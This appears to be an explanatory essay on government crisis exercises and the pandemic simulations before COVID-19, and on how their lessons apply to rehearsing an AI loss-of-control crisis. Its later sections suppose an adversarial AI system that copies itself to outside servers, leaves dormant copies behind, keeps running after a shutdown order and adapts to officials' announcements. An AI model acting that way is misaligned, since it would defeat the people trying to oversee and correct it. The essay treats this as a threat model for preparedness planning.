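# What nuclear and pandemic exercises teach about simulating an AI crisis

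## What a crisis exercise is, and the exercises compared here

A crisis exercise is a rehearsal in which officials, officers or outside experts receive news of an invented emergency, decide how to respond, and review their decisions afterwards. Armies were the first to hold such exercises. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* traces the practice to two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, who wrote rules for a Kriegsspiel, or war game, in the 1820s. The chief of the Prussian General Staff adopted the game in 1824, and other armies soon copied it. Governments began rehearsing nuclear war in the 1950s, attacks on computer networks in the 1990s, and pandemics around 2000.

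Some of those emergencies later happened in some form, so historians can compare the rehearsal with the event and judge how much it helped. There is a much smaller record for a crisis in which people lose control of an AI system, so planners who want to rehearse one have to borrow from the older exercises. How much they can borrow depends first on what each kind of exercise can test.

### Types of exercise

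The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster response in the United States, divides exercises into two groups in its *Exercise Descriptions*. People talk in the first group, which includes tabletops and games, and act in the second, which includes functional and full-scale exercises.

In a tabletop exercise, officials say what they would do as a scenario unfolds, without deploying any people or supplies. In the simplest version, they work through a list of problems in one fixed situation. In a more advanced version, a facilitator introduces new problems one at a time, by written message, mock phone call or video, and the players' decisions affect what comes next. Tabletops are good at exposing disagreement. For example, two departments can quickly discover that each believes the other has the power to close schools. But tabletops cannot test performance, so if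 an official says her agency would distribute antiviral drugs within 48 hours, nobody in the room can check whether it could.

In a wargame, another player or team also opposes at least one side's choices, and the clash changes what happens next. A wargame in which players handle diplomacy and public opinion as well as armed forces is usually called a politico-military wargame. In any wargame, NATO looks for players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback to the players on the results.

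Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Wargames* (2021) describes such a game, which staff at the US nuclear weapons laboratory played in March 2021 with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Four teams represented the United States, Russia, China and Japan in 2039, after an outbreak of haemorrhagic fever on an Alaskan island. Each day the teams read intelligence, bargained with one another and then submitted a turn setting out their aims and their public and covert actions. A control group ruled on the results and played the countries that had no team. After the fourth turn, when the players expected to stop, it added a fifth and gave them half an hour to decide. The laboratory calls this a tabletop exercise because it was small and short, but it was a wargame, because rival teams were changing one another's situation. Labels in this field are loose, so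 it is safer to classify an exercise by whether anybody was trying to make the players fail.

A wargame can show whether a plan holds up against an opponent, but not how likely an outcome is. The 2021 game reused a scenario from the previous summer with new players, and the results differed considerably. The UK Ministry of Defence includes among the method's limits that players make different choices from the same starting point and that a single run can show only that something is plausible.

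In a functional exercise, agencies use their real procedures and communications in real time, but no field units deploy. Controllers work from a script, which FEMA calls a master scenario events list, and a group of simulators feeds in events from the outside world. The exercise can reveal whether an alert reaches the right desk and how long it takes to pass on a decision. But because controllers use the script to keep participants within boundaries the planners set, a functional exercise is a poor way to learn what happens when somebody does something the planners didn't anticipate.

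A full-scale exercise puts people and equipment in the field, with ambulances driving and actors playing casualties. It is the only type that tests whether participating units' vehicles and crews exist and turn up. It is also the most expensive type and needs the most attention to safety. FEMA's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), recommends that agencies develop plans in discussion, refine them in smaller exercises and only then send units out.

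### One move, from scenario to corrective action

Suppose an island country imports most of its food through six container ports, and its government wants to rehearse its response to a cyberattack on them. The example is invented, but the exercise procedure follows FEMA's doctrine and British military practice.

Months ahead, a control team starts work. These are the staff who write the scenario, rule on the results of moves and decide what the players learn. They settle the background: a hostile neighbour, a dispute over fishing waters, and the same software running the cranes at every port. They also choose the players. The blue team stands for the country's own side, here a committee of deputy ministers. The red team stands for the neighbour and sits in another room. (British officers would say "red cell", because they keep "red team" for a group that attacks its own organisation's plans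 and assumptions.)

Play begins with an inject, a piece of news or a problem that the control team gives the players. In this example, cranes at two ports have stopped, and the private company that operates them suspects a software fault. The blue team has twenty minutes to respond. It argues about whether this is an accident, then orders all six ports to disconnect from the company's network and work the cranes by hand.

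The red team now learns that the ports have switched to manual operation. It leaves the cranes alone and instead uses access it set up earlier to shut down a fuel terminal. It also leaks forged emails suggesting that ministers had known about the fault for months.

Next the control team decides what effect all this had. The British ministry describes four methods. Umpires can use their own judgement, follow fixed rules and data, follow the rules but overrule the result, or agree on the outcome with the players. In this case a table of port data shows that manual working can handle 30 per cent of normal traffic, and the umpire cuts the figure to 20 because few of the drivers have worked without the software. The blue team learns about the traffic at once, about the emails from a mock news bulletin, and about the fuel terminal six hours later in game time.

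If the umpire had ruled instead that the cranes ran well by hand, the committee would have gone home believing that disconnection caused little disruption. The ministry warns that a game teaches false lessons if it overstates or understates a consequence, and that umpires who nudge results towards the average can hide how exposed a plan is to bad luck.

When play stops, the players meet for a debrief, which FEMA calls a hotwash, and the controllers and evaluators hold a separate one. In the players' debrief, the deputy transport minister says she had assumed she could order a private operator off its own network, and the government's lawyer says no such power exists. The evaluators then compare what happened with the plan, look for the underlying cause of any difference, and write the after-action report, which records what the exercise showed and what needs fixing. "The port plan relies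 on a legal power that no statute grants" is a stronger finding than "The committee was slow" because somebody can act on it.

It leads to a corrective action, which is a fix with an owner and a deadline. FEMA wants corrective actions to be specific and measurable, and wants agencies to track them to completion. "The transport ministry's legal director will submit a draft emergency power by 1 March" would qualify, but "Improve coordination with port operators" would be too vague.

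### Three purposes

The morning's play could have served any of three purposes, and sponsors often leave it unclear which one they had in mind.

To test a plan, a government needs the plan and a standard to judge it by before the exercise begins. Each FEMA standard specifies a task, a quantity and a time limit. A British wargame of 1905 shows what a good test can do. Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months simulating a war between Germany and France in which Britain would have to ship an army across the Channel. The Admiralty had expected to use 42 vessels and finish in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were working by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the result with a reworking of mobilisation plans, which is believable. It also credits the game with the Entente Cordiale, but Britain had signed that agreement with France in 1904,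 a year before the game. People who promote wargaming tend to overstate its effects, so the dates in their success stories need checking.

An exercise meant to teach its players succeeds or fails by what they can do afterwards, so the scenario need not be likely, nor the plan good. The ministry calls training games a "fitness programme for thinking", and FEMA asks facilitators to remind players that nobody will blame them for their choices. That promise helps people learn, but it suits a test less well, because testers have to record who missed which target.

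An exploratory exercise starts without a plan to evaluate. Between 1942 and 1945, a Royal Navy unit used games to work out how German submarines were attacking convoys at night. Players acting as escort commanders looked through a screen that restricted their view, as darkness would have. The games suggested, contrary to the existing assumption, that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships and using them as cover. This proved correct, but the games alone could not have established it, since exploration yields only a theory or a question. The US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) similarly notes that players often discover a need for decisions that nobody had anticipated.

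In 1966, Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised wargame designers to choose one primary objective, either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give them information for decisions. Sixty years later, *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, makes the second the priority for the Hub's own work. Under the framework, the research question comes first, the need for data determines the design, and the findings matter more than the event.

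The Los Alamos game shows why the advice is sound. The laboratory wanted to develop its staff and to see how people handle a crisis involving nuclear and biological weapons. Every player was a laboratory employee, and the game ended without a shot being fired. The head of the office that organised it was not surprised, since in his experience Los Alamos staff look for peaceful outcomes. This is not a problem for training, but it makes the peaceful ending very weak evidence of what Moscow or Washington would do in 2039.

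### The precedents

Most of the evidence on how well such rehearsals work comes from twelve exercises or series of exercises. Ten are American and two are British, so they provide little information about how other governments rehearse.

| Exercise | Date | Sponsor | Hazard | Players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIGMA | 1962–67 | US Joint Chiefs of Staff | Escalating war in Vietnam | Senior officials and officers |
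| Ivy League | 1982 | US Department of Defense | Soviet nuclear attack | Senior officials, with a former secretary of state as president |
| Proud Prophet | 1983 | US Department of Defense | War with the Soviet Union | Serving officers and officials, up to the defence secretary |
| Eligible Receiver | 1997 | US Joint Chiefs of Staff | Cyberattack | Government hackers against military commands |
| Dark Winter | June 2001 | Johns Hopkins University centre and partners | Smallpox attack | Mostly former senior officials |
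| Millennium Challenge | 2002 | US Joint Forces Command | War with a regional power | Serving forces against a red team under a retired general |
| Cyber Storm | Since 2006 | US Department of Homeland Security | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Agencies, states and private companies |
| Cygnus | 2016 | UK Department of Health | Influenza pandemic | Ministers, officials and local responders |
| Clade X | May 2018 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Pandemic from an engineered virus | Mostly former officials, as presidential advisers |
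| Crimson Contagion | 2019 | US Department of Health and Human Services | Influenza pandemic | Federal agencies, states and hospitals |
| Event 201 | October 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, World Economic Forum, Gates Foundation | Coronavirus pandemic | Leaders from business, government and public health |
| Pegasus | September–October 2025 | UK Department of Health and Social Care | Enterovirus pandemic | Ministers, all departments, devolved governments and local responders |

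Three of the pandemic exercises, Dark Winter, Clade X and Event 201, came from a university. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Tabletop Exercises* lists them as teaching and training resources, and describes the last two as intended to "illustrate" the decisions a severe pandemic would demand. Such exercises aim to persuade an audience as well as instruct the participants. A university centre also has no authority to assign corrective actions to a government department.

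Pegasus is at the other end of the range. The health department ran it with the UK Health Security Agency, and a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) called it the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Participants simulated the emergence, containment and mitigation of an enterovirus from a fictional island on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 respectively. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* classes it as Tier 1, which means ministers take part and the government activates COBR, its crisis committee. After live play ended, the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) statement promised a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026. Thousands of people took part, according to the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which schedules the full report for winter 2026.

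### AI loss of control

None of the twelve exercises concerns an AI system. Planners now want to rehearse AI loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and the people responsible cannot readily stop or correct it. Definitions in recent sources share that core but differ on how severe the situation must be before the term applies.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a broad expert assessment, defines loss of control narrowly, as cases in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in Gruetzemacher 2026, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*). Other definitions are looser. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat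 the loss as necessarily irreversible. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is looser still and includes systems that behave contrary to their instructions or depart from their operators' rules.

Stix and colleagues respond by grading the events. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and could go as far as human extinction. They based the grades on a plot of twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a stand-in for severity and arbitrary scales on both axes, and they acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact. The grades are still useful for choosing a scenario. Ministers would seldom have to deal with a deviation, and strict loss of control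 would leave them nothing to decide. Bounded loss of control would give a government choices to make, and four stand out.

An AI crisis exercise would have to settle who detects the event and how sure they must be. The developer, a cloud company or a victim may notice first. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of advanced AI must identify, respond to and report. A report still needs checking, and Gruetzemacher treats verification as a separate step after detection. He adds that some events could move faster than human decision-making, in which case waiting for certainty is also a decision.

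Once an incident is reported, the government still has to decide who takes charge. The technology ministry, the cyber agency, the civil emergency service and the armed forces could all make a case, and the choice depends partly on the kind of incident. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial incidents, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise. For adversarial incidents he recommends deliberate, authorised escalation, modelled on military crises. For accidents he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, so whoever takes charge will choose the wrong response if they misjudge the kind of incident.

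The hardest choice is what the government may shut down. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes. The lowest includes closer monitoring, isolating the system and automatic kill switches. The middle class covers shutting down networks and cutting off computing power. In the highest class, a government would cut electricity and industrial production and accept catastrophic side effects, including for patients on life support. Someone must have the authority to order each class of measures and to decide when to restore service. He argues that restoring service before the threat is gone would restart the crisis, since an adversarial system might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines. He bases his scheme on analogies with nuclear crises and market halts rather than on cases, which is one reason to try it in an exercise first.

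The last question is whom to tell. Companies need warning before their services are shut off, and other governments will want to know if copies of the system may be running on their territory or if a shutdown will affect their countries. The public will notice any measure above the lowest class. Unlike a virus, an adversarial AI system with network access might read an announcement of these measures as soon as anyone else does, so officials would have to decide what to say, and over which channels, before they acted.

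## Assumptions in pandemic scenarios, and what COVID-19 showed about them

Before a pandemic exercise starts, the control team chooses the virus, how it spreads, which drugs work against it, and often what the government has already done about it. In the four years before COVID-19, British officials rehearsed two outbreaks and American organisers rehearsed three. The last of the five exercises took place in October 2019, about two months before China reported an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. The real pandemic followed so soon that anyone can check each of the planners' choices against it.

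### Five invented outbreaks

Exercise Alice, the smallest exercise, came closest to the real virus. It was a one-day tabletop in London on 15 February 2016. Davies (2016), then England's chief medical officer, wrote in her invitation to participants that she had commissioned it because of a recent outbreak in South Korea of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a severe disease caused by a coronavirus. *The report on Exercise Alice* (Public Health England, 2016) sets out a scenario in which sixty people return from a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia, all apparently well. Ten days later, three of them arrive at three different hospitals with flu-like symptoms, when emergency departments are already busy with flu-like patients. Two of the three have been to a large gathering at a mosque. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts, and doctors can offer only supportive care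 because MERS has no vaccine or antiviral treatment.

Eight months later the same agency ran Exercise Cygnus on a far larger scale. More than 950 people took part over three days, from ministers in COBR to local emergency planners and prison staff. They worked from their usual offices by phone and email, which makes it a functional exercise in FEMA's terms. The scenario's virus was an H2N2 influenza called swan flu, which had emerged in June. Players began in the seventh week of the simulated British response. The government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it, and doctors were treating everyone with symptoms from the national stockpile of antiviral drugs.

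Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) gives different figures for the size of the simulated disaster. The introduction gives 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths in a pandemic affecting up to half of the population, and a later section gives about 450,000. The players' starting pack put the attack rate, the share of people who fall ill, at only 25 to 40 per cent. During the exercise, local groups worked from at least three sets of figures, all from the same data.

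The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also chose influenza. Its Crimson Contagion series ended in August 2019 with a four-day functional exercise involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists fall ill in China with H7N9, a bird flu that has begun to pass between people, and carry it home on their flights. Doctors detect the first US case in Chicago. The exercise starts 47 days later, with forecasts of 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead. The main class of flu drugs still works. The stockpiled H7N9 vaccine does not match the virus, but doctors can use it as a first, priming dose.

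The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote the other two scenarios. In Clade X, held on 15 May 2018, ten prominent figures played government leaders responding to an engineered form of parainfluenza, a common respiratory virus, in front of nearly 150 guests at a Washington hotel. The center's *Clade X* page warns that the inputs to its model were fictional, and the press headlines it lists give possible death tolls from 150 million to a billion. Scientific American's August 2020 article *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* reports that, in the scenario, half of the infected people had few or no symptoms, travel bans failed to stop the virus, and a vaccine took more than 20 months.

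For Event 201, in October 2019, the centre and its partners imagined a new coronavirus. In the scenario, it spreads from bats to pigs to farmers in Brazil, reaches a city with an international airport, and travels on to the United States, Portugal and China. It kills 65 million people in 18 months. A mock news report forecast financial turmoil lasting years, perhaps a decade.

These death tolls are a poor test of the planners, and we can learn more from the assumptions behind them. The Event 201 figure is more than four times the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. HHS's 586,000 looks much closer, since the American count of COVID-19 deaths passed it in the spring of 2021. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* puts the UK's total at more than 235,000 by the end of 2023, which is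 also within the range for Cygnus. But the exercises and the real pandemic reached similar totals in different ways. HHS assumed a virus that spread faster than the real one, and drugs that worked against it. Britain reached its total after repeated lockdowns and a mass vaccination campaign, neither of which appeared in Cygnus.

### Where the scenarios and the pandemic parted

The pre-2020 exercises made different assumptions, though people often describe them as sharing one set of mistakes. For almost every assumption that failed, at least one group of planners had assumed something else.

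| Assumption | Planners who made it | Planners who chose otherwise | What happened in 2020–21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The threat is influenza | Cygnus, Crimson Contagion | Alice and Event 201 (coronavirus), Clade X (parainfluenza) | A new coronavirus |
| People spread little virus before symptoms | Alice, through its definition of a contact | Clade X, where half of the infected had few or no symptoms | People without symptoms caused much of the spread |
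| Antiviral drugs work and are in stock | Cygnus, Crimson Contagion | Alice, with no drug at all | No effective antiviral pill until late 2021 |
| Containment soon ends | Cygnus, Crimson Contagion | Alice, which was all containment | Britain and the US lost control early; Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand did not |
| No long national lockdown | Cygnus | Crimson Contagion in part, with distancing and some school closures | The UK locked down on 23 March 2020 |
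| A vaccine is a long way off | Clade X, at more than 20 months | Crimson Contagion in part, with its priming dose | The UK began vaccinating in December 2020 |
| Leaders follow expert advice | Clade X, Crimson Contagion, Event 201 | None | The White House sidelined its own public health agency |

Influenza was a reasonable choice of scenario. Public Health England noted that it stood at the top of the government's risk register, and it had caused the most recent pandemic, in 2009. But choosing influenza brought three other assumptions with it. Planners can expect to have drugs, because governments stockpile them against influenza, and vaccines, because manufacturers already make them every year. They also expect fast spread. Influenza passes from one person to the next in roughly three days, which leaves tracers little time to find contacts before those contacts infect others. Planners who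 expect this treat containment as a brief opening phase and concentrate on the sick and the dead. The new coronavirus took closer to five days, which gave a well-organised country a chance to contain it.

The drug assumption was also hidden in the fatality rate. Planners for Cygnus began with a worst case in which 2.5 per cent of those who fell ill would die, and cut it to 1.5 per cent to allow for antivirals. If 1.5 per cent means about 450,000 deaths, then 2.5 per cent means about 750,000, so the scenario assumed that the stockpile would prevent about 300,000 deaths. Players discussed what to do when stocks ran low, and the evaluators recommended more work on it. Nobody had to consider a virus on which the drugs had no effect, which is what Britain faced four years later.

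The assumption about symptoms was in Public Health England's definition of a close contact, which covered anyone who had spent more than 15 minutes face to face with a confirmed MERS patient who had symptoms, in a household or other closed setting. That suited MERS, but it would have missed everyone who caught COVID-19 from a person who felt well. Participants in Alice asked whether the definition matched practice abroad and what counted as high-risk exposure, and one of the twelve actions they agreed was to review the evidence and recommend a definition. The Clade X planners designed a virus that people could spread while feeling well, and their players saw it spread undetected as a result.

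A scenario's starting date can settle a question for the players, and containment is the clearest example. In the Cygnus start pack, officials opened a study of the first few hundred cases on 5 September, closed it on 19 September, and stopped giving preventive drugs to patients' households on 26 September. Play began on 18 October, when the government in the scenario had already moved on from containment. Players in Crimson Contagion joined on day 47, when cases were climbing across the United States. On 12 March 2020 the British government stopped tracing the contacts of most people with COVID-19, and it did not resume nationally until late May. Officials had never rehearsed an alternative to the Cygnus script at national scale, though it would be too much to say they were following it.

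Scientific American reported in August 2020 that Taiwan had held outbreak exercises every year since SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, killed more than 70 people there in 2003. By that August, Taiwan had recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths. Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the biosecurity community had prepared for the start of an outbreak and for the vaccine at the end, but had neglected the "middle game". He meant testing and treating people, finding their contacts and quarantining them once cases are numerous. That description fits both the British and the American influenza exercises.

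Cygnus did not include a long lockdown. In the scenario, the government advised schools to stay open, and only 250 in England, about 1 per cent, had closed. Public transport ran as normally as possible, and fuel, gas, electricity and water supplies held up. Afterwards the evaluators recommended that the education department study the effects of closures on society and look at ways of keeping schools open, such as bringing back retired teachers. HHS's Crimson Contagion came closer to a lockdown. Some states closed schools at different times, which confused participants and exposed many knock-on effects, and government offices struggled to move their staff to remote work. But these were local measures in a four-day exercise, and participants did not have to decide how a whole country would live, or pay its workers, during months at home.

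The vaccine assumption was wrong in the opposite direction. Players in Clade X waited more than 20 months for a vaccine, whereas the first Briton outside a trial received a COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. If a vaccine is nearly two years away, suppressing a virus with restrictions looks like an expensive way to postpone the same deaths, but if it is one year away, each month of delay saves people who will then be vaccinated. An exercise with the slower timetable would teach ministers to give up on suppression too soon.

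No planners seem to have written a scenario in which a government ignored its own experts. According to Scientific American, most of the American exercises included confusion, but in none did the White House push aside the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as it did in 2020, when the agency stopped giving press briefings. The choice of players helps to explain this. Clade X's players included a former CDC director, a former commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, former senators and national security lawyers, and people like these tend to take expert advice seriously. Biosecurity specialists showed the same confidence outside the exercises in 2019, when they ranked the United States first of 195 countries for preparedness in an index built from more than 100 factors.

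Planners had mostly left testing out of their scenarios. The CDC sent test kits to public health laboratories on 6 February 2020, and three days later the laboratories were reporting that the tests did not work. No scenario had included a faulty national test. Kelly Wroblewski, who worked for the laboratories' association and had taken part in Crimson Contagion, told the magazine that simulations often overlooked testing. HHS did list diagnostics among the supplies that would run short. The British record is slightly better. Participants in Alice wanted a procedure for scaling up antibody tests and a plan for taking samples in the community, and the NHS pointed out that no systematic way of sampling existed.

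### What the planners got right

HHS correctly warned that the United States lacked the factories or raw materials to make almost everything it would need against pandemic influenza, including needles, syringes, protective equipment and N95 masks, which fit closely and filter out most airborne particles. Imports would not fill the gap, because every other country would be buying too. The department estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as it identified the new strain, and that any delay would let other buyers take the available stock. Within months of the report, hospitals and states were competing for scarce supplies.

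British participants saw part of the same problem. Protective equipment was one of the four main themes at Alice, where the suggestion was to draw on pandemic stockpiles. Exercise Cygnet, a one-day rehearsal in August 2016 for Cygnus, left unresolved who would receive equipment from the national stockpile and which private and voluntary providers would have to buy their own. But the Cygnus start pack listed ordering arrangements for respirators and protective equipment as already in place, so the players had little reason to ask whether suppliers could deliver.

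Crimson Contagion also showed that federal authority was unclear. Presidential policy allowed HHS to lead the response to a pandemic, but HHS could not assign tasks to other departments and had no money to pay them. HHS and FEMA kept their information on separate systems and both sent briefings to the White House, so participants could not tell which were official. States did not know which channel to use for requests, or why the federal government refused some of them. During the exercise, three of the twelve states reported that they were unclear about how the federal government would distribute vaccine and stockpiled supplies. Nearly all of them said so at the meeting afterwards, which suggests that the first count was too low.

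Most participants doubted that the president could use the Stafford Act, the law that releases federal disaster money, for a naturally occurring disease, and HHS concluded that the money was probably unavailable. But on 13 March 2020 President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under that act, and FEMA soon took over much of the coordination. The exercise had raised the right legal question, and a government lawyer with a week to prepare might have settled it before the pandemic.

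Misinformation and distrust also appeared in several exercises. The newsreader who closed Event 201 suggested that loss of faith in government and the media could outlast the economic damage. Cygnus produced better evidence, because Public Health England showed a small group of the public some of the messages officials wrote during the exercise. Public Health England was telling people to carry on as normal, with schools open, while the NHS was cancelling planned operations. The group thought some people would take the contradiction as a sign that officials were covering up the truth. The organisers cautioned that the group was a pilot and did not represent the public, but officials could have noticed the contradiction without any research.

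The most useful warning from Cygnus was about care homes. NHS planners proposed to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that the sector could take them. Private providers owned much of the capacity, and nobody could count it. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes, many without a COVID-19 test.

The warnings about care homes and about HHS's lack of authority were much more valuable than the predictions of shortages and confusion, which deserve less credit because any large emergency produces both. Each warning identified a particular arrangement that would fail and that somebody had the power to change.

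### "The wrong pandemic"

Baroness Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her first report on 18 July 2024. She said the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024), a summary by the barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn, explains that the country had prepared only for influenza and that there were significant flaws in how officials assessed risks and planned to manage them. Hallett also found that the government had failed to treat the new virus as an emergency for the whole of government, and that better processes might have avoided some of the deaths and the cost.

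The UK did rehearse a coronavirus outbreak, in Exercise Alice, four years before COVID-19. Most of what went wrong in its influenza exercise, Cygnus, would also have gone wrong with any respiratory virus. Public Health England concluded from Cygnus that British preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Of its 22 detailed lessons, only the two about antivirals depend on the virus being influenza. The rest cover areas such as hospital surge capacity, staff absence, social care, the storage of bodies, data and public messages. A government that had fixed all of those problems would have been much better prepared for COVID-19.

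This reply is right about capacity, but it does not refute the Inquiry's finding. The 22 lessons from Cygnus contain nothing on contact tracing, quarantine, border controls or mass testing. Seven of the twelve actions from Alice concern finding infected people and keeping them apart from others. They include an options plan for quarantine and self-isolation, a live database of contacts, and a briefing on South Korea, whose authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people. So officials had examined the right measures only for an outbreak of 50 patients, and left them out when they examined an outbreak on the right scale. Nobody put the questions from Alice to the ministers in Cygnus, although the same agency ran both exercises in the same year.

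Alice's organisers had reasons to choose a small outbreak. They judged the risk to UK residents to be very low and a large outbreak to be unlikely given the level of surveillance, and MERS had never spread widely outside hospitals and households. Even so, participants spent much of the day discussing quarantine without resolving it. Some thought compulsory isolation impractical and legally doubtful, while others were interested in holding people in hotels. If 650 contacts were enough to produce that disagreement, 650,000 would have forced ministers to consider the law, the funding and the use of hotels in 2016. But that scenario would have seemed strange to most participants, and the organisers might well have struggled to get ministers to attend.

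### How an assumption drops out of sight

The planners of Cygnus worked on it carefully for most of a year, and a scientific sub-group met in December 2015 and January 2016 to agree the modelling assumptions. The way the planners built the exercise explains why nobody challenged those assumptions later.

The scenario was already two years old. Officials had begun planning the exercise in 2014, postponed it because of Ebola, and then returned to the original scenario. In 2014 they had also held a mock meeting of SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies, and used its conclusions to write the background. When the exercise began, each participant received a summary of the situation and a list of actions from an imaginary COBR meeting the day before, which presented the planners' choices as things that had already happened.

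SAGE did not meet during the exercise, which the organisers acknowledged was artificial, and national participants relied on the scientific advice in the scenario documents. If a minister had asked whether the country could stop the virus spreading, instead of preparing for half the population to catch it, only the control team and officials reading from the same documents could have answered. They would have repeated the assumption that half the population would catch it.

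The exercises were also too short for players' decisions to change the scripted epidemic. Cygnus ran in real time over three days, and Crimson Contagion over four. People who catch a respiratory virus take several days to fall ill and longer to reach hospital, so nothing players ordered on Tuesday could have reduced admissions by Thursday. Closing every school in the country would have produced the same figures as doing nothing, so players in this kind of exercise cannot get better results by thinking of a better strategy.

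In the final stage, an evaluator from each organisation filled in a questionnaire that the design team had based on the exercise's objectives. The first objective was to exercise "organisational pandemic influenza plans", and many evaluators recorded that a plan was missing or out of date. The questionnaire had no question about whether influenza was the right subject for the exercise.

Two assumptions did come to light because people in the exercises challenged them. After Cygnus, the evaluators wrote that both the scenario and the players' responses rested on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how the public would behave. Eight members of the control team had played journalists who called press officers and published stories, and the official replies looked weak beside the stories. In Crimson Contagion, HHS had decided before play began that the government would stop giving seasonal flu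 vaccine. State officials raised so many concerns about this during the exercise that the evaluators put it in the after-action report, although they had not planned to test it. It probably helped that the states could see that an official had made the decision, since people in an exercise will dispute a colleague's decision but rarely a fact about the virus.

Planners can do something about this fairly easily by writing down the scenario's assumptions, giving a reason for each, and assigning someone to challenge them. They can then replay part of the exercise with one assumption reversed. In Cygnus, the obvious one to reverse was that the stockpiled antivirals would work, since the arithmetic shows how much depended on it. In a second run with useless antivirals, ministers would have faced 750,000 deaths with no medical means of preventing them, and at least one of them would very likely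 have asked about other ways to slow the spread.

The start pack for an exercise on AI loss of control might begin at nine in the morning, when a developer tells the government that one of its models has copied itself to outside servers. By noon, ministers must decide whether to order a shutdown. This opening assumes a clear warning, an identifiable system and a working off switch. In a real event, the first sign might be odd server bills that three companies explain in three different ways. Investigators might not know which model was responsible, or whether there was only one. The shutdown might also fail because copies were still running on machines that nobody had listed. The assumption that the off switch works matters most because, like the assumption about antivirals in Cygnus, it prevents most of the damage before anyone makes a decision. A control team should therefore run the scenario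 at least once with a shutdown order that goes out on time but has no effect.

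## Who plays the opponent: human enemies, viruses and AI systems

If the AI system in an exercise keeps running after the shutdown order, the control team needs a way to decide what it does next. War gamers use a red team to play the opponent, pandemic planners use equations, and organisers of cyber exercises have used human hackers since the 1990s. An AI system outside human control would resemble each of these opponents in some ways, but nobody designed these methods to simulate one. The comparison below assumes a capable AI system with internet access.

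| | Nuclear rival | Pathogen | Human hacker | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observes the defender | Yes, with spies and satellites | No | Yes, often from inside the network | Yes, including public announcements |
| Adapts | Yes, over hours or years | Only by mutation and selection | Yes, over hours or days | Yes, possibly within minutes |
| Has known goals | Largely | Has none | Usually money, secrets or disruption | Perhaps unclear even to its developer |
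| Can be deterred or bargained with | Yes | No | Sometimes | Unknown |
| Can copy itself | No | Yes, inside its hosts | No, though malicious software can | Yes, if it obtains its own weights and computers to run them |
| Can be played by a person | Yes | No need | Yes | In part |

The entries for the AI system are the least certain. Stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would take skill. Its goals are harder to identify than a general's, because developers train a system towards some behaviour and can't simply inspect it to find its goals. Nobody knows what a government could threaten to take from such a system, or offer it.

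### People for rivals, equations for viruses

A nuclear red team works because its members are people imitating other people. An American officer who plays a Soviet marshal already has much in common with him, including a wish to survive and a superior to answer to. The officer can also study decades of doctrine and past crises, and specialists know this kind of opponent well enough to catch many of the red team's errors, such as reasoning like an American. Nuclear rivals still misread each other, as some Soviet officials may have done during NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise.

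Planners can simulate a virus with a formula because it has no intentions to imitate. They need to know how many people each patient infects and how long that takes. Suppose there are 100 cases, each patient infects 2.5 others, and a round of infection takes five days. The sixth round, which ends on day 30, produces about 24,400 new cases (100 × 2.5⁶). If the players halve everyone's contacts on the first day, each patient infects only 1.25 others, and the figure falls to about 380. A fuller model would also count people who have recovered and are immune. In either version, players' decisions change the numbers in the formula, which then gives the next day's cases. A red team would be needed only if somebody had released the virus on purpose, and it would play those people.

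Growth equations stop working when the threat reacts to what it sees. A planner could write a formula in which copies of an AI system double every six hours, and it would give plausible figures until the blue team disconnected a data centre. A virus in that building would be stuck there, but an AI system might already have moved elsewhere, or it might stop spreading and wait, and a growth formula can't predict which.

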